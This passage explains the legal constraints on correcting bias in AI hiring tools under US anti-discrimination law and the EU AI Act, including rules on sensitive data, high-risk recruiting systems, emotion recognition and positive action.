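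The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, writing that even race-neutral actions, "when motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance, constitute intentional discrimination". If a court applied this to software, an employer that retrained a model to raise the selection rate of Black applicants could be liable even though the new model ignored race. A training penalty on differences between groups' scores, like the one Liff and colleagues used, would carry more legal risk than a correction aimed at inaccurate ratings. Deleting the word "women's" from résumés would also be safer if the employer did it because the word is irrelevant to writing software than if the employer did it to balance the shortlist.

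The ban does not cover age or disability. Federal age law protects people from being passed over for being too old but not for being too young, so it leaves more room for corrections that help older applicants. Some state laws also protect younger people. Disability law can require an employer to treat someone differently, for example by providing a human captioner.

Measuring selection rates does not change anyone's score, so the ban does not prevent an audit. But an audit can reveal a disparity that applicants might use in court if the employer ignores it, and correcting the disparity could lead to a claim from applicants whom the correction disadvantages. Workday succeeded in keeping its tests confidential, which gives companies a reason to run audits through their lawyers. Applicants and researchers would then know less about how the tools perform.

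### The European Union

European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough. They must also limit access to the sensitive data, not share it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

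Synthetic data like FairCVtest cannot show how an employer's own raters treated real applicants, so a developer of hiring software may be able to meet this test. Gender and age are not on the list of sensitive data, so developers can use them under the ordinary data protection rules. The special permission matters mainly for ethnicity and disability.

The Act classifies software for recruiting and evaluating job candidates as high-risk. Developers must examine their training data for bias, document how the system works, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. Employers must disclose the system's use to applicants and assign people to oversee it. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May the EU's negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027. They also agreed to extend the permission to process sensitive data beyond high-risk systems, though the processing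 must still be strictly necessary.

The EU has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025. The ban covers software that infers emotions from biometric data such as faces and voices, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The European Commission's guidelines also apply it to recruitment, so the positive-emotion score that Singhania and colleagues built from interview videos would probably be illegal in the EU. Software may still detect that an applicant is smiling, but it may not infer that the applicant is happy. A system that analyses only the transcript, like HireVue's, falls outside the ban because words alone are not biometric data.

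A bias correction can be unlawful even when the law allows the processing of sensitive data. EU equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, its equivalent of disparate impact, and allows some positive action to help disadvantaged groups. But in *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically gave women preference over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. Software that added points to every woman's score could meet the same objection, while a model trained not to use clues to gender would be much easier to defend.
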